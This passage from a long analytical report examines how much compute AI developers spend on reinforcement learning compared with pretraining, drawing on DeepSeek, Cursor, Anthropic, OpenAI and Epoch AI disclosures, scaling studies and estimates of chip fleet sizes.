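Here R(C) is the share of correct answers after compute C, R₀ is the share before RL, and A is the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

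In the largest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, a model has made 76% of its possible gain when compute reaches twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times. A further tenfold increase in compute could add at most the remaining 2%. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems, so a developer can still improve results by changing either.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers predicted a ceiling of 0.645 from the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within their error margin of 0.02, which they took from three repeated runs of the same method. They also trained Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family, and a fit to its first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its progress up to 45,000. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to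 the same part of the largest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

One of these forecasts covered a doubling of compute, and the other nearly a tripling. Applying them to a run of Grok 4's apparent size would mean extrapolating by a factor of several hundred. Shen and colleagues add that a run that stops well short of the plateau cannot show where the ceiling is. Most of their own runs covered only the part of the curve before it flattens, so they fitted a straight line to that part, with every tenfold increase in RL compute adding the same amount of performance.

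Khatri and colleagues also compared design choices by whether they raised the ceiling or only helped the model reach it sooner. Computing the model's final layer at higher precision, MiniMax's remedy for the mismatch between its generating and training software, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three other choices also raised it: changing the loss function (which determines how rewards alter the weights), ignoring groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward, and retiring problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

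Larger batches and longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. With a length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000, the model improved more slowly at first but later overtook the one with the shorter limit. Model size also made a big difference. The larger model, Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute.

Other choices, such as how the trainer averages its updates over rollouts and how it normalises rewards, mostly affected speed. Letting the generator keep producing rollouts while the trainer updates the weights led to a similar performance ceiling, but the model reached it sooner.

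The distinction became less clear once the researchers combined the best choices into a single method, ScaleRL. Removing one component at a time barely changed the ceiling and mostly affected speed. A choice that raises the ceiling of a weak method may therefore do little to raise the ceiling of a strong one.

Short experiments could also give misleading results. Some methods did better than others at low compute but worse by the end, and the method the team started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. To compare variants of ScaleRL, the team ran each for 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run used less than a quarter of the study's compute, and comparisons and other long runs used the rest. A product developer would probably divide its compute differently, but it would still need experiments long enough to expose methods that fail late.

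The study's hardware also provides a check on Nesov's estimate. In runs with 80 chips, 64 generated rollouts and 16 trained the model. If generation takes 2N operations per token, training takes 6N, and the trainer used every token, then average utilisation across all 80 chips was about 27% of that of the 16 training chips. In the same chip time, RL would then perform about a quarter as many operations as pretraining, or fewer if the training chips had lower utilisation than in pretraining. The model was small, so the agreement with Nesov's estimate of a fifth may be partly luck.

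Khatri and colleagues trained models to answer single questions, mainly in mathematics. A joint run on mathematics and programming followed similar curves, but they left multi-step agents to future work. They fitted the curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training set. Scores on a separate mathematics exam also rose, but the study did not establish how far the gains extend to other kinds of task.

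### DeepSeek-V3.2 and other open disclosures

In December, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. For R1 and R1-Zero, the share had been 5.3% of GPU-hours. DeepSeek argued that open models had fallen behind the leading closed ones partly because their developers spent too little compute on post-training.

The new model was developed from DeepSeek-V3. If "pre-training cost" means V3's 2.664 million H800-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 H800-hours, worth about $530,000 at $2 an hour. That is 1.8 times the figure for R1 and R1-Zero. DeepSeek also trained the model on another 944 billion tokens to introduce a new attention mechanism. Counting that stage as pre-training would raise the minimum by about 6%, assuming it took as many GPU-hours per token as V3.

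A larger uncertainty is how far above 10% the true figure was. The budget covers all post-training, including fine-tuning, so RL alone may have cost less than 10%. Since DeepSeek compared costs, post-training's share of operations was probably lower than its share of cost. At 3–20% utilisation, 266,000 H800-hours would amount to about 1–6% of the operations in V3's pretraining.

DeepSeek spread this compute over several models. It trained specialists from the same base model, each with large-scale RL, in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It then used the specialists to generate training examples for the final model, which it trained for thousands of further RL steps on a mixture of tasks. For the agent training, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. An outsider who counted only the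 released model's RL run would miss the RL used to train the specialists, and half of the specialist domains were agentic.

The new attention mechanism also makes outside estimates harder. In V3.2, a small component scans the earlier text and selects 2,048 tokens for the main model to use. Applying V3's operations per token to long rollouts would therefore overstate total compute, as with MiniMax's model.

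Other developers released less comparable figures. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes RL for a 560-billion-parameter model on "tens of thousands of accelerators". DeepSeek used far fewer chips for R1, 512, but Meituan's total compute can't be calculated without the duration of the run. Ten thousand chips would match the combined GPU-hours of R1 and R1-Zero in 15 hours.

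The non-profit Allen Institute for AI reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) that post-training its 32-billion-parameter model took about nine days and that pretraining used most of the GPU-hours. It put the cost of training at $2.75 million, or about 1.4 million H100-hours at $2 each. The nine days can't be converted into a share of compute without the number of chips used at each stage. The institute also ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because theory gives less guidance there than in pretraining. It tested the intermediate models repeatedly, and this took a larger share of compute than in pretraining because reasoning models write long answers.

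None of these open disclosures comes close to parity. If the true figure for V3.2 was close to 10%, DeepSeek's reported share roughly doubled in the eleven months between R1 and V3.2. At the rate in Epoch AI's May forecast, tenfold every four months, RL compute would have grown more than 500-fold over the same period. Either DeepSeek was far behind the frontier in RL compute, or RL compute at the frontier was growing more slowly than the increase from o1 to o3 had suggested.

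### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

Ord argued in October 2025 that RL had seemed to deliver large gains for the compute it used mainly because developers had started with so little of it. He based this on how much information RL provides and how performance has responded to compute.

The first appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Choosing one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, which leaves about 3 bits per token to learn for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and at most a millionth of a bit for an agent that writes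 a million tokens before receiving its reward.

One bit is the maximum even for a single rollout, and the model receives it only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A task the model passes a quarter of the time gives 0.81 bits of information per rollout, while one it passes 99% of the time gives 0.08. By this measure, training an agent to be highly reliable takes especially large amounts of compute, because most attempts succeed and reveal little.

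Ord acknowledged that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measures of what it does learn. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. Information also differs in value, since whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much pretraining text is of little use. DeepSeek's R1-Zero illustrates this difference. If each of its 5.3 million answers received a pass-or-fail reward, they supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet training on them turned a base model into a capable reasoner. The bit count is therefore weak evidence about how much a model's scores will improve.

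Ord argues that RL succeeds despite its low efficiency because it teaches narrow skills in depth. RL improves the skills the developer trains for, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose. If that is right, a developer that wants a broadly capable agent has to train it on many kinds of task, and low efficiency could lead to more spending on RL instead of less.

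The second part relies on two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. One plots accuracy against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which is the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing shows that each axis covers a roughly 100-fold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. Ord concluded that RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude to produce the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, and matching a threefold increase would take ten times as much.

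The o3 chart from the launch video is broadly consistent with this. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude. Extending the two charts' slopes, a gain of 60 percentage points would take about 4,000 times as much RL compute on the o1 chart and 7,000 times as much on the o3 chart. Ord rounds these up to 10,000. He also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't confirm the rule independently.

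To compare RL with pretraining, Ord started from estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude to convert from inference to RL gives a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL for the equivalent of one GPT generation. Ord thought developers had already increased RL by about that factor while at most doubling total training compute. Another such increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in Colossus with five data centres the size of Colossus.

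### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument. Adding inference often does seem more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough attempts or long enough reasoning. But RL also lets models complete tasks that they could not have completed before with any amount of inference. The exchange rate between RL and inference therefore applies only after RL has taught a model to use longer reasoning.

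The main objection to Ord's rule is that it comes from slopes read off a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, for models from one company and mostly one kind of exam. Epoch AI added that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of the training cost. Better algorithms, and especially better and more varied tasks, have probably improved the returns since then. Much of the work has also gone into new domains, and a mathematics exam would not measure the gains there.

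Epoch AI cited the comparison of methods by Khatri and colleagues as evidence that the slope can change. In that comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on a logarithmic scale of compute. If the slope in Ord's numbers doubled, a gain that took 10,000 times as much RL compute would take 100 times as much, and the equivalent of a GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much instead of 1,000,000.

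The comparison does not show that frontier developers have achieved this. Epoch AI noted that Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3. Slopes also depend heavily on what researchers measure. On the curve for the largest ScaleRL run, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes about five times as much compute, which looks far better than Ord's factor of 10,000. But that gain has a low ceiling, and the test problems closely resemble the training problems. The published data support Ord's claim that returns were poor for o1 and o3 on the AIME, but they are too limited to show how much later models gain from more compute.

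Epoch AI also disputed how long extra inference would stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper inference makes RL cheaper too, since RL systems spend much of their time generating rollouts.

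### How far RL compute can grow

Ord expected easy growth in RL compute to end soon after parity. In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point and might manage one more tenfold increase. After that, growth in total training compute would limit RL, as in Epoch AI's May forecast, and developers would get further gains mainly by letting models reason for longer. Chips that might otherwise have gone to training would then go to inference.

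Epoch AI's position implies no such stopping point. If returns to RL keep improving, developers have a reason to keep adding RL compute after parity, as far as their chips and budgets allow. Better methods could also let a developer reach a given level with less RL, so greater efficiency does not by itself imply a larger RL budget.

The ScaleRL curves flatten, so training the same model on the same problems for ten times as long eventually brings almost no improvement. Larger models, longer rollouts and new tasks raise the ceiling on performance, and larger models and longer rollouts also increase the compute for each rollout. New tasks may be the hardest of the three to obtain. In the Grok 4 broadcast, a presenter said that useful problems become scarcer as a model improves, because each must be hard enough to teach the model something and have an answer that can be checked reliably.

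Shen and colleagues tested how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL, using chess as a substitute for language because it takes less compute. They pretrained small models on records of human games, then applied RL on puzzles with a known best move. Small budgets were best spent almost entirely on pretraining, but the best share for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% of all operations for a model with 20 million parameters. With more pretraining, each later increase in RL compute also improved the model more.

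By that evidence, RL's share should rise as budgets grow, but larger RL budgets would also justify more pretraining. On another measure, which counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL did little for the larger models, and the same compute often achieved more in pretraining. Their largest model had a billion parameters, so the 32% is not a forecast for frontier developers.

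## 2026: reports of RL above pretraining, and of smaller totals than expected

On 9 February 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI-assisted code editor, released Composer 1.5, a model for programming agents. Cursor said post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model, a stronger claim than xAI had made about Grok 4. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which was less than outsiders had estimated. Both disclosures can be true, because RL compute can grow relative to pretraining compute while both remain small.

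### Composer 1.5 and its borrowed base

Cursor built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and scaled RL 20 times further, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's own post. Digital Applied, an agency, repeats the comparison with pretraining. Cursor's post gives no total in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

The two ratios give a rough lower limit for Composer 1. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training was RL, a twentieth of that compute was at least about 5% of the base model's pretraining, close to the 5.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1 and R1-Zero. Cursor would then have gone from about DeepSeek's share to using more compute for RL than for pretraining in one version. Part of the increase may have come from longer rollouts. Composer 1.5 writes out its reasoning before acting and summarises its context when it runs out of room, so a single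 attempt can continue past the model's length limit.

Cursor did not say whether it was comparing operations or chip time. Operations seem more likely, because outsiders can estimate a base model's pretraining operations from its parameters and training tokens. They cannot know how many GPU-hours it took unless the developer publishes the figure, as DeepSeek did.

Cursor would not name the base model of Composer 1. According to the software developer Simon Willison, when Hacker News users asked whether it was a fine-tuned open model, the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's main focus was RL post-training. Most likely, another company had paid for the pretraining. A company that starts from a finished model can put nearly its whole compute budget into post-training, and if it chooses a small base, its RL compute can easily exceed the compute used to pretrain that base.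 If Cursor's base was the size of DeepSeek-V3, matching its pretraining would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, or about 9 million GPU-hours at 10% utilisation. Matching a base pretrained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's estimate for Grok 3, would take about 90 times as much.

Cursor's model also doesn't need to be as broad as a general-purpose developer's. In Sequoia Capital's podcast transcript *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano compared a model to a storage drive, because its weights can hold only so many bits. On that view, a company that sells only a coding tool gains by using that capacity for what programmers need, and loses little if heavy RL on coding tasks makes the model worse at other things.

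### Composer 2.5

Cursor did name the base of its next models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. According to its announcement of Composer 2.5, both start from the same version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic put about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute in Cursor's own additional training and RL. If the other 15% was Moonshot's training of the base, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did.

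That would be the highest ratio of any model discussed so far, but it rests on a blog's description of a graphic, and it is not a figure for RL alone. Cursor made Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on a large mixture of mostly code and then applying RL. The 85% presumably includes a similar pretraining stage, and the share that was RL is unknown.

A rough calculation suggests the figure is possible. At 10N FLOP per RL token and 6N per pretraining token, using 5.7 times the compute of pretraining means processing 3.4 times as many tokens. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, Cursor would have needed 50 to 100 trillion RL tokens, or 0.5 to 1 billion rollouts of 100,000 tokens each. Cursor described running hundreds of thousands of coding environments at once to train Composer 1. With 300,000 environments and ten minutes per rollout, a billion rollouts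 would take 23 days, so the number of rollouts is no obstacle. At 10% utilisation, the training would take about 46 to 92 million H100-hours, 300 to 600 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1 and R1-Zero. At $2 an hour, that would cost $90 million to $180 million, which is high but not absurd for a company that depends on the result.

The table puts the published shares on one scale. The last column expresses each as a percentage of the base model's pretraining.

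| Model | What the developer reported | Which share | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, January 2025 | GPU-hours for both stages | Chip time | 5.3% |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Two equal bars, no units | Not stated, probably chip time | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Budget for all post-training | Money | More than 10% |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Compute for all post-training | Not stated, probably FLOP | More than 100% |
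| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of total compute, including further pretraining | Not stated | About 570% |

Only the R1 and R1-Zero figures are detailed enough for a reader to recalculate the share. The others are ratios from announcements, charts or a budget statement, and three of them include, or may include, more than RL.

Cursor announced alongside Composer 2.5 that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, on a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. On the assumptions above, Composer 2.5 took 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, including Moonshot's part, and the new model would take 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁶. This time Cursor and SpaceXAI's compute budget must also cover pretraining, so RL's share will probably fall even if the amount of RL compute rises.

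### Anthropic's totals below 10²⁶ FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on social media. He added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, that many used considerably less than that, and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. The fullest account of both statements is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

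Whether the limit constrains RL depends on whether it covers all of training or only pretraining. backslashN (2026) reports in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the limit includes post-training and RL. The report is second-hand, but it links to McCandlish's account and nobody in the thread disputes it. If it is right, RL for most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its share of training compute.

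The size of the surprise is clearest from Nesov's estimates. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nesov had worked backwards from Anthropic's prices, its likely profit margin and the efficiency of its chips. In reply to backslashN, Nesov revised the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

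6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The fourfold error came mostly from the estimate of training tokens. A model's price is some evidence of its size, because a larger model costs more to run, but almost no evidence of how many tokens its developer trained it on.

With the revised figure, at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be left for RL under the limit, or 37% of pretraining. This upper bound rests on a guess that Nesov had adjusted to fit the limit, so it isn't independent evidence. If pretraining ran at 40% utilisation and RL at 10%, those 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about one and a half times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Anthropic could therefore stay within the limit and use more chip time for RL than for pretraining, even though RL would involve far fewer operations.

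Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, most likely the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the line, and considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for the first version of Fable. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next and larger model, which Nesov guessed would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of an earlier forecast. If the largest models are the exceptions, the small totals apply to most of Anthropic's releases but not necessarily to its strongest models, which may have had the most RL. McCandlish's remark about advancing the frontier suggests that the models below the line are not all minor, but it does not identify them.

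Several choices about what to count could also move a total of this kind:

- A developer may count only the operations in which the trainer learns from rollouts, or also those that generated them. For agents like those in *Divergent Paths*, this can change the RL figure several-fold.
- A model may start from an earlier one. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue to pretrain existing models, and the total then depends on whether it includes the earlier training.
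- A stronger model may write training examples for a weaker one, as in DeepSeek-V3.2. The compute for the stronger model's RL, and for writing the examples, may appear in neither total.

Anthropic has not published how it handles any of these. Experiments are a separate matter, since the statements concern the training of released models.

Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which Kaplan says have contributed more to capability than extra compute in recent years. Kaplan considers it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, the threshold in several laws. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A developer whose final runs are small may therefore still need many chips.

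### Gains in capability with almost no change in the base model

Kaplan's article was a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss measures how well a base model predicts text that it has not seen in training. For a text of T tokens, it is

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

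where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

Developers measure loss before RL starts, so two models with the same loss have equally good base models by this measure, and a difference in their abilities must come from something else. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these values:

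| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company measured them on its own code. The index scores are easier to compare, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration.

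Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss, and 7.6 of those points came with version 3.7. OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by 0.002. For comparison, Anthropic's models gained 9.5 points in 2026 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much a better base model raises the score. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss would account for less than one of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 also scored 12 points below o3 despite its much better base. The estimate of less than one point attributes GPT-4.5's whole gain over GPT-4o to pretraining, so it is too high if OpenAI had also improved its post-training in the meantime.

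The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher on the index than Fable 5, with a similar loss (0.248 against 0.250). An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

RL is the most likely cause of the largest gains, since OpenAI described o1 and o3 as products of RL, and xAI and DeepSeek got similar results the same way. But the data rule out only one other explanation, a better base model, and only as measured by loss on a company's own code, which could miss improvements in how a base model handles other subjects. Fine-tuning on worked examples may also have improved over the same period. Reasoning models also write much longer answers than GPT-4o did, so part of their advantage comes from using more inference compute on each benchmark question, though RL taught them to use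 it.

Flat losses also don't show how much RL compute a developer used. R1-Zero became a strong reasoner with RL that took under 4% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pretraining. A gain of 20 points could come from RL that used a few percent of pretraining compute, or from RL that used as much compute as pretraining. Scores and losses can show where progress came from, but measuring RL compute requires a count of operations or GPU-hours.

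### Why the pattern of 2024 and 2025 may not continue

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded from a chart by OpenAI that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison because a new tokenizer can change the loss without changing the model's ability. This does not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which came after the change.

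*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test text was a small sample. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026. Its loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Anthropic used different test text from OpenAI's, so a flaw in OpenAI's sample is less likely to be the whole explanation.

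METR's analysis found no comparable acceleration in capability, as measured by the Epoch index. Scores rose sharply in 2024 and 2025 while losses stayed flat, and in 2026 losses fell sharply without a matching jump in scores. The relation between the two is therefore too unstable to use for estimating how much RL contributed.

Base models are improving faster, so it is uncertain whether RL's share of compute is still growing. Developers may have moved compute back to pretraining, as Epoch AI expected OpenAI to do with GPT-6, or they may have found better data and algorithms that need no more compute. Anthropic's totals are more consistent with the second explanation for most of its models. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which explanation applies to its models.

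Changes in the speed of progress are also hard to match to the rise of RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models and RL became important. But April was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. That gap weakens the connection to RL but doesn't refute it, because such a break can't be dated precisely.

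In a recent post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, also about twofold. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it could not instead be the same effect of large-scale RL on reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

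If that is right, Anthropic expanded RL most in the second half of 2025. The gains of the three Sonnet models complicate the argument because they show that Anthropic was already improving its models through post-training in 2024 and early 2025. That post-training could still have been small compared with that of o1 and o3. GPU-hours for successive Claude models could settle the question, but Anthropic has not released them.

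### What the largest developers have disclosed

By early December 2026, xAI was the only one of the largest developers to have published a ratio of RL to pretraining compute for a named model. The ratio came from an unlabelled chart for Grok 4, which was then seventeen months old. OpenAI had reported that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and had published the pretraining losses of 13 models. It had not published the RL compute or the RL share for any of these models, including GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models.

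Anthropic has given an upper limit for the total compute of most of its 2026 models but has not divided it between pretraining and RL. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how it allocates compute across the company, not within the training of one model. Google appears to have published no figure for RL compute. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI in publishing their losses. Anthropic did so four days later, and 机器之心 then reported calls for Google to do the same.

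The table lists possible amounts of RL for a Claude model just under the limit. It assumes a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, split between pretraining and RL in different proportions, with RL at 3–20% utilisation.

| RL relative to pretraining, in FLOP | RL compute | H100-hours of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13–85 million |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 47–312 million |
| 100% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 70–468 million |
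| 300% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 105–702 million |

Even if the total compute is known, the GPU-hours used for RL could vary 50-fold. RL's share of the compute and the hardware utilisation contribute about equally to this uncertainty, so a developer that disclosed only the share would still leave a sevenfold range. Disclosing the GPU-hours themselves would remove almost all of the uncertainty.

The ratio may become harder to interpret. Kaplan argues that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would turn to smaller base models with much heavier RL, and might move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Cursor's further pretraining on code already falls between the two stages, and the 85% figure for Composer 2.5 counts it as part of one of them. GPU-hours for all training, with the stages listed separately, would not depend on where a developer draws the line between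 stages.

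## The fleet from 2023 to 2026: its size and what it is used for

The largest developers have disclosed more about the size of their fleets than about RL, but they mostly give figures in electrical power or money, which outsiders have to convert into numbers of chips.

### OpenAI's fleet, from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The data centres it used drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

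Electrical power grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while computing power grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt. By these estimates, a gigawatt ran about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 0.9 million in 2025, so a figure in gigawatts is of limited use for estimating computing power without some idea of which chips are in use.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI converts the power OpenAI added into an equivalent number of H100s. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It then divides the added power by the power each chip needs in its server, which is 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for the newer GB200, plus about 14% for other computing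 equipment. It weights each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second, so a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

That peak is twice the 16-bit peak used in the GPU-hour calculations in earlier sections. The two figures can still be combined, because Nvidia's recent chips all run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI thinks the figures probably cover only the computing equipment, and gives a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other building systems. If they do, the fleet at the end of 2025 would have been only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents.

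Epoch AI made a second estimate from typical rental prices and OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the power estimate. The agreement for 2025 supports the conversion to H100-equivalents, but both methods probably rest on figures that came from OpenAI. If OpenAI had left part of its fleet out of both, the two estimates would still agree.

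### Five developers in December 2025

Epoch AI made similar estimates for four other developers. The last column restates each 90% interval as a distance from the median.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | −36% to +61% |
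| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | −10% to +14% |

SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two well-studied sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest because they share chips with their parent companies, and the uncertainty is more about how those chips are divided than about how many there are. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that pay to use Google's Gemini models. Meta uses much of its fleet for the systems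 that choose posts and advertisements.

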